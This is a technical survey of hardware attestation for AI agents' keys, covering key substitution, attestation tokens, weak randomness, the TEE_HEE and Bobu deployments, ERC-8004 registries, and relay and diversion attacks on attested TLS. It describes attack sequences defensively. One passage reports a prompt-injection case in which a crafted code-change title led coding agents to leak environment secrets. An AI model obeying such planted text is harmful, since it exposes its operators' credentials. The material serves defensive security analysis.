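The report data can also carry the hash of a single output. In a small experiment, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) combined the hash of a synthetic agent record with a fresh nonce and put the result in the equivalent field of a quote from a TPM security chip. When the experimenters substituted a forged record, the check failed. They make no claim about hardware security, and the record didn't come from a working agent, but the test shows how an agent could tie an output to a quote without having a key. The agent would need a new quote for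 every output, whereas with a key it needs only one quote for any number of signatures.

### Key substitution

Many services will receive an agent's key in a certificate, a statement by a certification authority that a public key belongs to a named party. To get one, the agent sends a certificate signing request, or CSR, which contains its public key and a signature made with the private half. Another IETF draft, on CSR attestation, describes how to add hardware evidence to the request. According to Reddy and colleagues, the authority then verifies the signature and the evidence independently and has no standard way to tie one to the other, so both can be genuine even if they concern different keys.

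An operator could exploit this in four steps:

1. He generates a key, K_bad, on his laptop.
2. He obtains genuine evidence for K_good, a key that the attested agent generated inside its TEE.
3. He signs a request for K_bad with K_bad and attaches the evidence for K_good.
4. The authority finds a valid signature and valid evidence, and issues a certificate for K_bad.

The operator can now sign orders on his laptop while everyone who trusts the certificate believes the key is in a TEE. Reddy and colleagues call this **key substitution**. The defense is to compare the key in the evidence with the key in the request and reject the request if they differ. The same attack works on encrypted web connections when a server presents genuine evidence but authenticates with a certificate whose private key is somewhere else.

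*Potential attestation attack*, a 2023 message to an IETF list, warned that an attacker could impersonate an attested machine unless the attestation results were tied to a key that only that machine held. It also reported finding no field for such a key in the IETF's draft format for attestation tokens.

### One token or two

An attestation token is a signed list of claims in a standard format. Reddy and colleagues propose tokens with a field for the agent's public key and a new field that describes how the key is protected, using the HSM attributes "extractable", "never-extractable", "sensitive" and "local". Their draft is an individual submission still in progress, not a standard.

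In the **combined model**, the platform's attestation key signs a single token with the measurements, the nonce, the agent's public key and the key's attributes. The verifier then makes these checks in order:

1. It verifies the signature on the token and follows the certificates up to a root that it trusts.
2. It confirms that the key attributes are present, and compares the measurements with the reference values to decide whether to believe them.
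3. It confirms that the token contains exactly one nonce and that this is the nonce it supplied.
4. It takes the public key out of the token.
5. It compares this key with the one that the other party has used to prove possession, for example by signing the CSR.

Step 5 has to compare the keys' mathematical values, because two programs may encode the same key differently. The verifier also has to enforce the token's start and expiry times.

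The **split model** uses two tokens so that the component that describes keys can run with fewer privileges than the component that measures the platform. Reddy and colleagues added it in June 2026, drawing on *An EAT-based Key Attestation Token*, an earlier draft by Brossard, Fossati and colleagues (2025). The lower-privileged component has its own signing key, called the key attestation key. The platform's attestation key signs the platform token, which contains the measurements and the public half of the key attestation key. The key attestation key then signs the key token, which contains the agent's public key.

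The verifier first checks the platform token's signature, nonce and key attributes. It then uses the public half of the key attestation key, which is in this token, to verify the signature on the key token. Next it checks the key token's attributes and nonce, and compares the agent key with the key whose possession was proved. The tokens need no separate link, because only the holder of the key named in the platform token could have signed the key token.

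Leaving out any of the checks gives an attacker something to exploit.

| If the verifier skips | the attacker can |
|---|---|
| The signature on the single token or the platform token | Write a token with any measurement and any key |
| The comparison with reference values | Run his own program in a genuine TEE and have it make false claims about a key |
| The key attributes | Use a key that he imported from outside, even if the token openly records this |
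| The nonce in the single token or the platform token | Replay a token from before the machine was shut down or altered |
| The signature on the key token | Combine a genuine platform token with a key token that he wrote himself |
| The nonce in the key token | Combine a fresh platform token with an old key token, for a key no longer in use |
| The comparison of the two keys | Sign with K_bad while showing evidence for K_good |
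| Proof of possession | Register the agent's public key under his own name and take credit for the agent's signatures |

It isn't clear that current chips can produce these tokens. The draft requires the platform's attestation key to sign the key's attributes directly, as claims from the attested environment. Fossati objected in March that this would mean adding new functions to the component that holds the attestation key. Reddy had replied to an earlier message that the design worked with evidence that platforms already produce, but the August version still has the requirement. A program on TDX or SEV-SNP can fill only the 64 bytes of report data in the quote, so for now an agent on these chips would have to put a hash there, which the draft warns against. That method still needs the comparison of keys, the nonce and the proof of possession.

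The draft also doesn't remove the need to audit code. It assumes the attested environment generates the agent key and never exports it in readable form. If that assumption is false, the attributes in the token are false too. When the environment is a virtual machine running ordinary software, premises 3 and 4 are still the only grounds for believing those attributes.

### Two quotes with the same measurement

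A measurement identifies a program but doesn't distinguish between running copies of it. If an operator starts the same image on two machines, both produce quotes with the same measurement. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that an SEV-SNP processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with its own key, even when two machines boot identical images. A secret in one copy is therefore not available to the other, but the measurement doesn't show which copy has it.

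This matters when a checker collects evidence in pieces. Suppose the trading agent runs in a guarded data center, and the operator also runs a second copy in his basement, where he has extracted its key with laboratory equipment. He sends the marketplace a quote from the data center containing the marketplace's nonce, and another from the basement containing the hash of the extracted key. Both signatures are valid and both measurements match the reference value. If the marketplace treats equal measurements as proof that the quotes came from a single source, it will conclude that the extracted key is safe in the data center.

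The simplest protection is to have one quote cover both the nonce and the key, as Microsoft's hash does. If two quotes are needed, both can contain the hash of the same public key. Each copy of the program generates its own key and puts only that key in its report data, so two quotes with the same key must come from the same copy. The report data of one quote can also contain a hash of the other piece of evidence, as Omega does to tie a GPU's report to a virtual machine. In the split model, the key attestation key links the two pieces of evidence.

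A program can generate a new key pair each time it starts and put the hash of the public key in its attestation report. This also ties the key to that run of the program. According to *Implicit end-point attestation for trusted channel establishment in the keystone TEE* (Bruno, Sisinni and colleagues, 2026), Intel researchers proposed this design for SGX in 2019. Its drawbacks are that the other side has to learn a new key after every restart and has to understand the hardware's evidence format.

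Bruno and colleagues instead derive the key from the program's measurements and the platform's configuration. A changed program gets a different key, so if the old key is still in use, that implies the program hasn't changed. A certification authority checks the attestation once and issues an ordinary certificate. After that, other parties need to check only the certificate. This is more convenient, but the key identifies a program on a platform rather than a single run. Two runs with the same measurements and configuration would presumably derive the same key, so other parties couldn't use it to tell the runs apart.

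A third approach keeps a server's long-lived name without moving the long-term key into the TEE. In a message to an IETF list, Nathanael Ritz (2026) suggests that this key could sign a short-lived credential for a key that the TEE has just generated. But the operator may still hold the long-term key and could sign a credential for a key on their own laptop. The checker therefore needs the attestation to know that the new key is in the TEE, because the credential only ties that key to a name.

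### What "generated inside" leaves open

Even if all five premises are true, an attacker might be able to work out the private key. Suppose a defect left the program's random number generator with only 2³² possible starting states, about 4.3 billion. An attacker could run the published code on his own computer from each starting state and compare the resulting public keys with K. When he found a match, he would have the private key without any access to the TEE. The argument therefore needs a sixth premise, that nobody can predict the generator's output.

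The quote is not evidence for this premise. Sardar and colleagues point out that on SEV-SNP, software inside the virtual machine typically generates the workload's own keys, using the operating system or a cryptographic library. The hardware can therefore produce a valid signature over the hash of a weak key.

A flaw from 2025 shows how this could happen. The processor instruction RDSEED gives software random values, often as a starting point for generating keys. AMD found that on its Zen 5 processors, including server chips, the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of RDSEED could return zero far more often than chance would allow while signaling success. The 64-bit form worked correctly. AMD rated the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10 and released most of the fixes between late October and December 2025. In the meantime, it suggested that software use the 64-bit form, or treat a zero as a failure and try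 again.

Sardar and colleagues don't conclude from the flaw that AMD's internal generator for platform secrets was defective, or that any particular attested system produced weak keys. But some cryptographic software can be built to take its starting values from this instruction, so a fault in the processor could affect an agent's key. A checker can look in the source code for AMD's workarounds, or for a generator that mixes several sources of randomness. Requiring an up-to-date machine helps only with new keys, because a patch doesn't strengthen keys generated earlier.

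Copied state is a second danger. If two virtual machines start from the same saved random number generator state and add no fresh randomness, they will generate the same key, and each can correctly attest that it generated the key inside. Asad and colleagues include snapshots among the attacks a malicious host can attempt, although SEV-SNP encrypts the memory and detects attempts to replace it with old contents. State on disk is easier to abuse. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on protecting services that route requests to language models, warns that a program has to defend its saved state against a host that restores an older valid version. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this, because the older version still decrypts correctly.

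Ganesan proposes a way for services to detect copied keys. Each signature covers a counter that must increase every time. If two copies of an agent sign for the same service, one of them will eventually send a number that isn't higher than the last one the service received, and the service revokes the key. However, the service can't tell which copy was the original, and it won't detect the copying if an operator stops the original before using the copy, because the counter keeps increasing as expected.

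The program may also leak the key after the attestation. Reddy and colleagues write that their mechanism doesn't guarantee that the key stays protected or that nobody can export it later. An auditor checking premise 4 also has to search the code that writes log files, crash reports and backups.

For an AI agent, the search has to include anything the model's input can lead it to do. If the model can read files and send messages, and the key is in a file, the agent may send the key to someone even if the source contains no instruction to export it. Ganesan describes a 2026 attack in which a crafted title on a proposed code change hijacked several coding agents and led them to leak secrets from their environment. As far as Ganesan's account shows, those agents weren't running in TEEs, but a TEE wouldn't have stopped them from sending the secrets out.

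Ganesan addresses this by putting the keys in a separate process that the model can't read. The model can request an action, but the separate process decides whether to sign, based on limits that a person has approved. To establish premise 4, an auditor then has a much smaller program to read. An attacker who plants text for the model can still make the agent request signatures within those limits, but can't obtain the key.

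## Agents deployed with such a chain

A few developers have combined code attestation and key attestation on live services. Almost the only record is their own posts and documentation, which are best read as case reports. These reports can show that the two kinds of attestation work together outside a laboratory, and where an ordinary account or a hurried launch leaves a gap. They are not enough to estimate how often such a chain works as intended, because the developers chose what to report and none of them describes an outsider trying to break it.

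### TEE_HEE and the hidden human

TEE_HEE, a language-model agent that went live on X on October 29, 2024, is the most fully documented example. Nous Research, an AI developer, built it with Teleport, a project of the blockchain company Flashbots.

Nous Research wanted to solve what it calls the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man inside. Its example is Truth Terminal, a popular AI character on X whose operator had to paste in its posts or manage its passwords. Followers could not check whether the operator passed on the model's words faithfully. A promise to stay away from the account wouldn't have helped, since nobody can prove they have forgotten a password. Nous Research therefore wanted an arrangement in which no human ever knew the credentials.

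This was easy for the agent's Ethereum wallet. Whoever holds the private key controls the wallet, so the program generated the key inside an Intel TDX machine and never passed it to an outside service.

The X account was harder because it started out in human hands, and X offers several ways back into an account besides the password. The program had to close all of them:

1. The developers gave the program the address and password of a mailbox at Cock.li, an email provider that allows accounts with no recovery option. Using a browser inside the TEE, the program confirmed that the mailbox had no recovery option and replaced its password with a newly generated one.
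2. The program logged in to X, generated a second password and set it on the account.
3. It made the mailbox the account's contact address and removed any phone number, connected applications and open sessions.
4. It then obtained an OAuth token, a credential with which software can use an account without the password. The token allowed it to read, post and send direct messages.

The mailbox came first because anyone who can read an account's email can usually reset its password. Nous Research then switched from the browser to the token because the interface was cleaner and less likely to trigger X's checks for suspicious activity. After that, the agent posted every 30 minutes.

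### What the quote supports

The program requested its quote immediately after the password change and put the account's username in the report data. The argument is the same as for a key's origin, with a password in place of the private key. If the measured program writes the username in the report data only after it has taken over the account, a quote containing that username shows that the takeover happened. If the program also never reveals the new password, the developers don't know it.

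According to Nous Research, a quote with the username can exist only once the agent has exclusive ownership. But in the sequence above, the program changes the password before it removes the phone number and the open sessions, so a quote produced immediately after the password change could not show that those were gone. An auditor would have to check the source code to see when the program produces the quote.

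Unlike a key, an account also can't be connected to the program by a mathematical test. Anyone can verify a signature, but readers of a post on X have to trust that X let in only someone with the right credentials. Nous Research suggests that the agent sign each post with its wallet key and that readers treat only signed posts as its own. Readers would then need evidence that the wallet key belongs to the attested program. Nous Research mentions only the username in the report data, while Phala, which develops the Dstack framework that ran the agent, lists a commitment to a key among the attestation's contents.

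### The claim against its own terms

Ecosyste.ms' index entry *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), which reproduces the project's description, lists three requirements for an autonomous agent. It must have sole access to its accounts, outsiders must be able to verify that no human intervenes, and the transfer of control must be technically irreversible.

By design, TEE_HEE did not meet the third requirement. Seven days after launch, the program was to print the credentials to a log so that a human could recover the account or hand it to another AI. This was a sensible precaution for an experiment, but it limits the claim of exclusive control to one week. The attestation quote has no matching expiry date, so someone who checked it on the eighth day would find the same valid signature and measurement, although a human might by then have the password. Nous Research also doesn't say which clock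 counts the seven days. If the program relied on the host's clock, the operator could have moved it forward to trigger the release early.

There seems to be no public record of what happened when the week ended. The index entry shows that someone changed the code repository on November 7, nine days after launch, but not what they changed or who controlled the account by then.

The second requirement isn't fully met, because the quote doesn't cover the remote model. The agent reached that model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models run by various companies, and Nous Research acknowledges that it trusted OpenRouter to carry out the requests faithfully. Someone at OpenRouter could have written the replies by hand. This is unlikely, but the project set out to rule out a hidden human entirely.

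Sole access is the best supported of the three, at least against the developers, but it doesn't extend to the companies that run the accounts. X can suspend an account or reset its password, and whoever administers the Cock.li server could presumably read a reset message. Nous Research acknowledges that X is poorly suited to such an agent, and proposes that platforms also run part of their login systems in attested hardware.

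The operator could also switch off the single machine the agent ran on. This doesn't undermine the central claim, because stopping an agent is different from posting in its name. An off switch may even be desirable. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Andrew Miller of Teleport and Flashbots, lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining crypto and AI.

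### Whether an outsider could repeat the check

Nous Research writes that anyone can download the code and reproduce the measurement, but Phala's walkthrough of the check suggests this was only partly true.

The developers released the source code about three hours after announcing the agent, and anyone could download the quote, the container image and the base image of the virtual machine. An outsider could verify Intel's signature on the quote and then check the last of the quote's four runtime registers, which covers a log with three entries: a hash of the file system, a hash of the application's configuration file, and a hash of a certificate. Phala recomputed the register from these entries and got the value in the quote.

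The configuration file specifies the container image that the machine should run, so the file's hash ties the agent's program to the quote. But the developers had also put API keys in this file, so they couldn't publish it. Phala used a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Phala's proof shows that a file with the measured hash has the expected image name, including the image's own hash, at a particular position.

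It proves nothing about the rest of the file, which can include startup arguments and environment variables, either of which can change what a program does. An outsider therefore knew which image the file named but not all the settings it ran with.

Phala says the first three registers identify the Linux kernel and the initial file system. In the decoded quote, however, the second and third contain only zeros, their starting value, so nothing had been recorded in them. Phala doesn't address this. Software inside the virtual machine writes the log behind the fourth register, so an altered kernel could write the same three entries. Nous Research describes the quote's initial hash as covering the entire machine image, in which case an altered kernel would change the hash. In its later documentation for machines on Google's cloud, Phala says the initial hash covers only the virtual firmware.

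Finally, the builds weren't reproducible. Phala wrote that the base image was "not fully reproducible" at the time and recommended reproducible container images. An outsider would have had to take the image apart to learn whether it matched the published source, and so whether the takeover followed the described order.

Tools for this framework have since changed. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide to checking Dstack programs, describes attested builds and a planned page that will show the quote beside references to the source code.

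Thirty-four minutes after the launch announcement, someone created a cryptocurrency called $TEE. Phala read too much into the attestation data when it assured readers that the data made it easy to verify that the agent and the coin had no link. At most, the data could show that the measured program contained no code for creating or trading the coin. The hardware did not measure what the developers did with their own wallets. Nous Research stated that the experiment had no affiliation with any token, but readers had only its word for this.

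### Bobu's Magic Show

The Teleport team had earlier tried several of these methods on a simpler program. *TEE-enabled Social Games*, by Sun, MacArthur and colleagues, describes a livestreamed magic show for Azuki, a brand of digital collectibles, and its character Bobu. Audience volunteers let the show's application post from their X accounts, and for the trick the accounts all posted together.

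The application needed to post once from each account. X had no permission that narrow, so each volunteer had to grant a token that allowed reading, posting and following other accounts. In an ordinary application, the owner could keep these tokens and reuse them after the show, or lose them to a thief. According to Sun and colleagues, a zero-knowledge proof wouldn't have helped, because whoever computed it would have needed the tokens and could have stolen them.

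Sun and colleagues call their answer a "chain of custody", a set of records from which an auditor can account for all the software that could have used the tokens:

- The program ran in an Intel SGX enclave and kept the tokens there. The team published its source code, its container image and the quotes.
- The enclave generated an Ethereum key. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, recognized the matching public key as the one allowed to issue posting permissions.
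- The same contract, on the Arbitrum blockchain, counted the uses of each permission. An operator might have restarted the enclave from an old saved state in which nobody had posted yet, but the count on the blockchain would still have shown that the permission was spent.
- The enclave also generated the key for the website's encrypted connections, and the certification authority Let's Encrypt issued a certificate for it. Public logs list the certificates issued for a web address, so an auditor could look for any certificate whose key didn't appear in one of the quotes.

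The last item defends against key substitution. An operator with a second certificate for the same address could have collected the volunteers' tokens on an ordinary server. The logs would have exposed the extra certificate afterwards, but they wouldn't have stopped him.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they had no security audit, kept changing the code until shortly before the show, and relied on an outside company, QuickNode, for blockchain data. False data from QuickNode could have disrupted the one-post limit. They aimed to stop a curious administrator or a hacked server, not a government. The owner of the application's developer account at X could also have revoked the application's access during the show. TEE_HEE probably had the same weakness, since its setup instructions also call for a developer account.

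They left the audit results for a later post, so their account explains how someone could check the show but doesn't report that the check succeeded.

TEE_HEE took more control from people than Bobu did, because its program took over the account itself. Bobu's volunteers kept their accounts and could withdraw permission at any time, and the enclave had exclusive use of only the token.

### Agents registered under ERC-8004

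Followers of TEE_HEE had to find its quote in a code repository. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard that would give agents a shared place to publish such evidence. It would set up three registries on Ethereum-type blockchains: one for agents' identities, one for ratings from their clients, and one for independent checks, including checks of TEE attestations.

Little of this information is on the blockchain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the deployed version, in which the identity registry issues each agent a transferable token that points to a registration file stored elsewhere. The registry can also hold the address of a payment wallet. To change the wallet, the owner must supply a signature made with the new wallet's key, which proves possession of the key but doesn't show where it came from.

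An agent's registration file can list "tee-attestation" among the kinds of trust the agent supports, as in the example in a later version of the standard on Ethereum's site. The agent's owner writes this file, so the entry is only a claim. De Rossi and colleagues left it to the registry's users to check even whether an agent's web address belongs to the agent.

The third registry is used to check the quote. In the 2025 draft, a request to this registry contains a hash that commits to the attestation data. A smart contract acting as verifier checks the attestation and records a result between 0 and 100. The standard defines the format of the request and the answer but leaves the check to the contract's author. Relying parties would therefore have to read the verifier's code as well as the agent's, to make sure the verifier compares measurements as well as checking certificates.

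This question was still hypothetical on the main networks in the spring of 2026. Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and rating event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to May 13, 2026, and found no deployment of the validation registry on any of the three.

Most of the 173,473 registrations counted weren't working agents. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and at least one declared service, or about 12,000 agents (7% of the total). *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (Lehmann, 2026) gives a much larger total of 1,172,447 registered services, presumably because it covers other networks or a later date, and describes validation as still in development. Neither figure is a count of agents with attested keys, and there seems to be no independent count of them.

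Without the third registry, a relying party might use ratings instead, which are a poor substitute. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of the reviewers, depending on the network, as probable members of coordinated groups. The median cost of raising an agent's average rating above 90 out of 100 was less than six cents.

Phala has published a tutorial for an ERC-8004 agent with a key from a TEE. The key is derived deterministically inside a TDX virtual machine, so the same inputs produce the same key. The developer registers the agent on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network, and verifies its attestation through a contract called TEERegistry. According to Phala, users then get responses signed with a key that matches the registered one.

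The tutorial gives weaker evidence about the agent's code than this suggests. The virtual machine boots a development version of the operating system as a coding environment. After it boots, the developer logs in with a password, edits a settings file and starts the agent from the command line. Unless another step measures the agent's files, the quote therefore identifies only the coding environment, and the developer could start a different program under the same measurement. Because the key derivation is repeatable, anyone with the password could perhaps also obtain the agent's key. A version for real use would put the agent in a measured container and remove the login.

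HackQuest's *TEE Agent*, a hackathon entry, follows the standard's route more closely. It runs the agent itself on Phala's TDX hardware, requests validation, and links clients' ratings to the result. It too runs on a test network, and the only description of it comes from its own team.

### The cases side by side

In each case, the developers applied the attestation to credentials they would otherwise have held themselves. The table shows how much this achieved. It describes the ERC-8004 agent as set up in Phala's tutorial, because other agents under the standard may hold their keys differently.

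| | TEE_HEE | Bobu's Magic Show | ERC-8004 agent in Phala's tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key origin | The program generates the wallet key and both passwords inside the TEE | The enclave generates its Ethereum and website keys; X issues the posting tokens | The virtual machine derives the key, and can derive it again |
| What the hardware or boot software measures | File system and configuration file, with open questions about the kernel; not the model | The program that posts for the volunteers | The coding environment, but apparently not the agent started inside it |
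| Who can check | Anyone can check the quote and image, but not rebuild them exactly from source | Anyone can compare the quotes with the code and the certificate logs | Anyone can consult a contract on a test network |
| What remains in human hands | The credentials after seven days, the power switch, the model service, and the companies behind the accounts | The volunteers' accounts, the developer account at X, and the supply of blockchain data | The password to the machine, the settings file, and the registration |

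All three also depend on the operator being unable to extract secrets from a machine he can physically reach. TEE_HEE's operator had physical access to its machine, if Nous Research's remark about pulling the plug is literal.

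## Formal analyses of attestation over a network connection

These agents publish their evidence for anyone to read. But a marketplace that connects to its trading agent over the internet can have a valid quote and still be connected to a different machine from the one that produced the quote.

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts most internet connections, including those to any web address that begins with https. Before exchanging data, the two computers carry out a handshake in which they agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence to such a connection.

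Much of the recent formal work on attested TLS comes from Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several groups of co-authors, who use ProVerif. The user models each party's messages and the attacker's abilities, and states the property that should hold. ProVerif then tries to prove the property for any number of simultaneous connections. If the property fails, ProVerif can often produce a sequence of messages that breaks it.

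The attacker in such a model can read, block, change and invent network messages, but can't break the cryptography. A proof therefore doesn't cover programming errors, and it covers stolen keys only if the model lets the attacker steal them. The model may also be wrong. *SEAT Working Group meeting*, the minutes of a March 2026 meeting of the IETF's working group on attested TLS, reports that a participant raised this concern and that Sardar replied that a conference was reviewing the models. Readers can trust an attack more easily than a proof because they can follow its messages by hand.

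### The order of events in a handshake

In these models the agent is the server and the marketplace is the client. A handshake in TLS 1.3, the current version, goes roughly as follows:

1. The client picks a secret number x and sends the value gˣ, along with a random TLS nonce.
2. The server picks a secret number y and sends gʸ. Both sides can now compute the shared secret gˣʸ, which an eavesdropper who has seen only gˣ and gʸ cannot.
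3. The server sends its certificate and signs a hash of the messages so far with the matching private key.
4. Each side sends a "finished" message, which confirms that both have seen the same handshake.
5. The two sides exchange application data, such as orders and prices.

After step 2, the client has a shared secret with another party, but it can't tell who that party is until it checks the certificate and signature in step 3.

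The hardware can sign the evidence before, during or after the handshake. With attestation during the handshake, which the researchers call intra-handshake or early attestation, the evidence usually travels with the certificate in step 3.

### Diversion to another copy of the program

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analyzed RA-TLS and TLS-a, two protocols that do not provide the link between key and name that an ordinary certificate does. In both, the server sends attestation evidence in place of its certificate and signs the handshake with an ephemeral (temporary) key that the evidence covers. Intel researchers introduced RA-TLS in *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018). TLS-a, an IETF draft, adds a nonce so that the evidence is fresh.

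The client then knows which program it has reached, but not whose copy of it. The protocols check that the evidence is intact, that it belongs to the ephemeral key and (in TLS-a) that it is fresh, but the wrong server can pass all of these checks. Sardar and colleagues found that an attacker can redirect a connection to any server anywhere that runs the same software in a TEE, which they call a **diversion** attack.

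Suppose two rival traders each run the published trading agent. An attacker who controls part of the network could divert the marketplace's connection from one trader's agent to the other's. Every check would pass, so the marketplace would send one trader's account details to his rival.

The danger is greater if an attacker has compromised a TEE, because they could divert connections to it. Sardar and colleagues warn that a single compromised TEE could undermine all attested TLS connections. In practice, it would presumably threaten only clients that accept evidence from that type of hardware.

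A server can avoid diversion by keeping its ordinary certificate and adding the evidence to it. Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* that the two serve different purposes, since a certificate supports trust in a peer's network name but gives no assurance about its software. Dropping the certificate causes the loss of identity, regardless of when attestation takes place. Sardar and colleagues' later work starts from a model of attestation during the handshake in which they had already fixed diversion.

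A client could also accept only particular chips. It would then need a trustworthy list of chip identifiers, and participants in the SEAT debate have asked where that list would come from. Meta has one possible answer for message summaries in WhatsApp. Its *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) says that Meta records the identities of its authorized host machines in an outside transparency log. A small developer who rents a different cloud machine every week would find this harder.

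### Relay of genuine evidence

In a diversion, the client reaches a real TEE that belongs to somebody else. In a **relay** attack, the attacker passes the client's challenge to a genuine agent and presents that agent's evidence as his own. His own machine may have no TEE.

*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* described relay attacks in 2018 and put information in the certificate to tie the evidence to the connection. The newer work examines whether such ties still hold if the attacker learns the agent's ephemeral private key.

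*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026), accepted at the security conference ESORICS, models an attacker who controls the network, can contact the genuine agent and, in some cases, holds this key. The attacker might get the key through a bug in the agent's code, or because someone outside the TEE generated it and sent it in at startup. Sardar and colleagues add weak randomness as a third route. The attacker does not get the hardware's attestation key.

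The researchers tested seven choices of report data. A server can use the TLS nonce from step 1 or a separate attestation nonce that the client sends. It can also use its own public key or the "early exporter", a value that both sides derive from the client's first message.

| | Report data | Where Sardar and colleagues or Sardar and colleagues found it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TLS nonce | An earlier version of Meta's system |
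| 2 | Attestation nonce | – |
| 3 | Early exporter | – |
| 4 | Server's public key | – |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | – |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Meta's updated specification |
| 7 | Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | Version 6 of an IETF draft |

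An attacker can defeat the first choice without stealing a key. He sends the client's nonce to a genuine agent and gets back a quote that contains it. Since the quote doesn't cover a public key, he can use his own for the rest of the handshake.

The sixth choice resists this simple version, because the quote contains the agent's public key and the attacker can't sign with it. If he has stolen the private half, he can proceed as follows:

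1. The marketplace tries to connect to the agent, and the attacker intercepts the connection and the attestation nonce.
2. He opens his own connection to the genuine agent and passes on the nonce.
3. The agent returns a quote with the correct measurement, the nonce and its public key.
4. The attacker answers the marketplace with his own gʸ, forwards the quote, and signs the handshake with the stolen key.

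The marketplace finds nothing wrong, but the attacker holds the same session keys as the marketplace. The agent took part in a different session, with different keys.

### Three levels of binding

The property that the attack breaks has a short formal statement:

for all ev, a, b: ClientX(ev, a) ∧ ServerX(ev, b) → a = b

Here ev is a piece of evidence. ClientX(ev, a) means the client accepted ev in a session with secret a, and ServerX(ev, b) means the server produced ev in a session with secret b. If the two secrets must always be equal, nobody can move evidence from one session to another. In the attack above, ev is the same on both sides but a and b differ.

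Sardar and colleagues distinguish three levels according to the secret in question.

| Level | Secret | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shared secret gˣʸ | gˣ from the client and gʸ from the server |
| 2 | The client's handshake traffic key | gˣʸ and the complete first message from each side |
| 3 | The client's application traffic key | gˣʸ and all messages up to the server's "finished" |

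A binding at one level implies the levels below it, so a mechanism that fails at level 1 also fails at levels 2 and 3. Sardar (2026) reports in a March 2026 summary, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, that every mechanism on the team's list failed level 1. (That list included the combination of the TLS nonce and public key in place of the fifth combination in the table above.) He also says that any mechanism based on the server's public key assumes that the private key doesn't leak, an assumption behind much of the later argument.

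To fix this, the team proposes changing the signature message in step 3 and adding a new cryptographic value that ties the evidence to the connection. According to Sardar, this reaches level 2. However, the level 2 key encrypts only the client's "finished" message, while the level 3 key encrypts a customer's secrets.

Evidence sent during the handshake is hard to get to level 3 because the application key depends on the messages up to the server's "finished", and the evidence is in one of those messages. A quote containing a value derived from that key would have to contain a value derived from itself. Sardar says the team believes such evidence cannot reach level 3 without breaking other properties of TLS, which is a weaker claim than a proof.

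After the handshake, the application key exists and the server can produce evidence that depends on it. Sardar co-wrote a separate draft that does this with exported authenticators, an existing method for proving an additional identity inside an open TLS connection. An abstract on an IETF mailing list describes how both sides could exchange evidence in this way.

### The advisories and their scores

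The researchers told the first vendor, Cocos AI, about the relay attack in October 2025. Cocos AI, a platform for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines, acknowledged the attack publicly in February 2026. *CVE-2026-33697*, an entry in the public catalog of software flaws, followed in March. It covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware and lists a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The platform tied the evidence to the ephemeral key but not to the TLS connection, so an attacker who stole the key could relay a session.

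In Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs*, the company repeats the researchers' finding that the implementations from Meta, Edgeless Systems and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, were vulnerable too. The timeline in Sardar and colleagues' September 2026 draft shows what happened next:

- The consortium's prototype went into the archive on July 22, and the authors of the IETF draft that it implemented withdrew the draft the next day.
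- Edgeless Systems published an advisory with a score of 7.4 on July 29.
- Privasys, another vendor, published several advisories in early September and moved two of its components to attestation after the handshake.

Sardar and colleagues consider the current systems from Edgeless Systems and Meta still vulnerable. Meta implicitly disagrees, since it describes the check that the quote contains the connection's public key as binding the report to the session. Meta's server generates a new key pair for every request, so an attacker would have to steal a key and use it during a single connection. This makes the attack harder, but security still depends on keeping the key secret.

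Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without reporting the relay attack, and one of its reviewers told the team that the review had not used formal methods. However, an appendix to the firm's *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026) lists extraction of the RA-TLS key as a threat scenario.

The number of advisories overstates the number of separate flaws. Sardar and colleagues list 14 published entries, but the first three concern the same flaw in Cocos AI, and seven come from Privasys. Some entries describe mistakes that could occur with any timing. One version of Cocos AI could accept an AMD quote with empty report data (9.1). An Edgeless Systems advisory with a score between 9 and 10 concerns policies that fail to detect some substituted container images.

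The same draft predicts 26 more entries, some with scores above 9. Those scores are the researchers' own preliminary estimates, although they say developers have confirmed eight of the flaws. They also compare the 7.5 with lower scores for attacks on the hardware and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of the field. The comparison supports this conclusion only weakly, because two of the hardware attacks in it have no score.

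### How likely is a stolen key?

The dispute at the March meeting was mainly about the stolen ephemeral key. Ionuț Mihalcea of Arm, a co-author of the remaining draft for attestation during the handshake, asked why the analysis considered only a leak of this key when an attacker might get another key. An attacker who can read the agent's memory could perhaps take the session keys directly, and then attestation after the handshake wouldn't help either.

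Sardar replied that he didn't deny the other cases, but that a key can leak briefly, or leak from whatever system supplied it. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, a summary by a security-monitoring service, describes the threat more narrowly, saying the attacker needs physical access or an advanced attack on the processor. The seriousness of the flaw therefore depends on how a given agent handles its keys. If the agent generates a key inside the TEE for each connection and never exports it, the attack is much harder than if an outside system supplies the same key to many machines.

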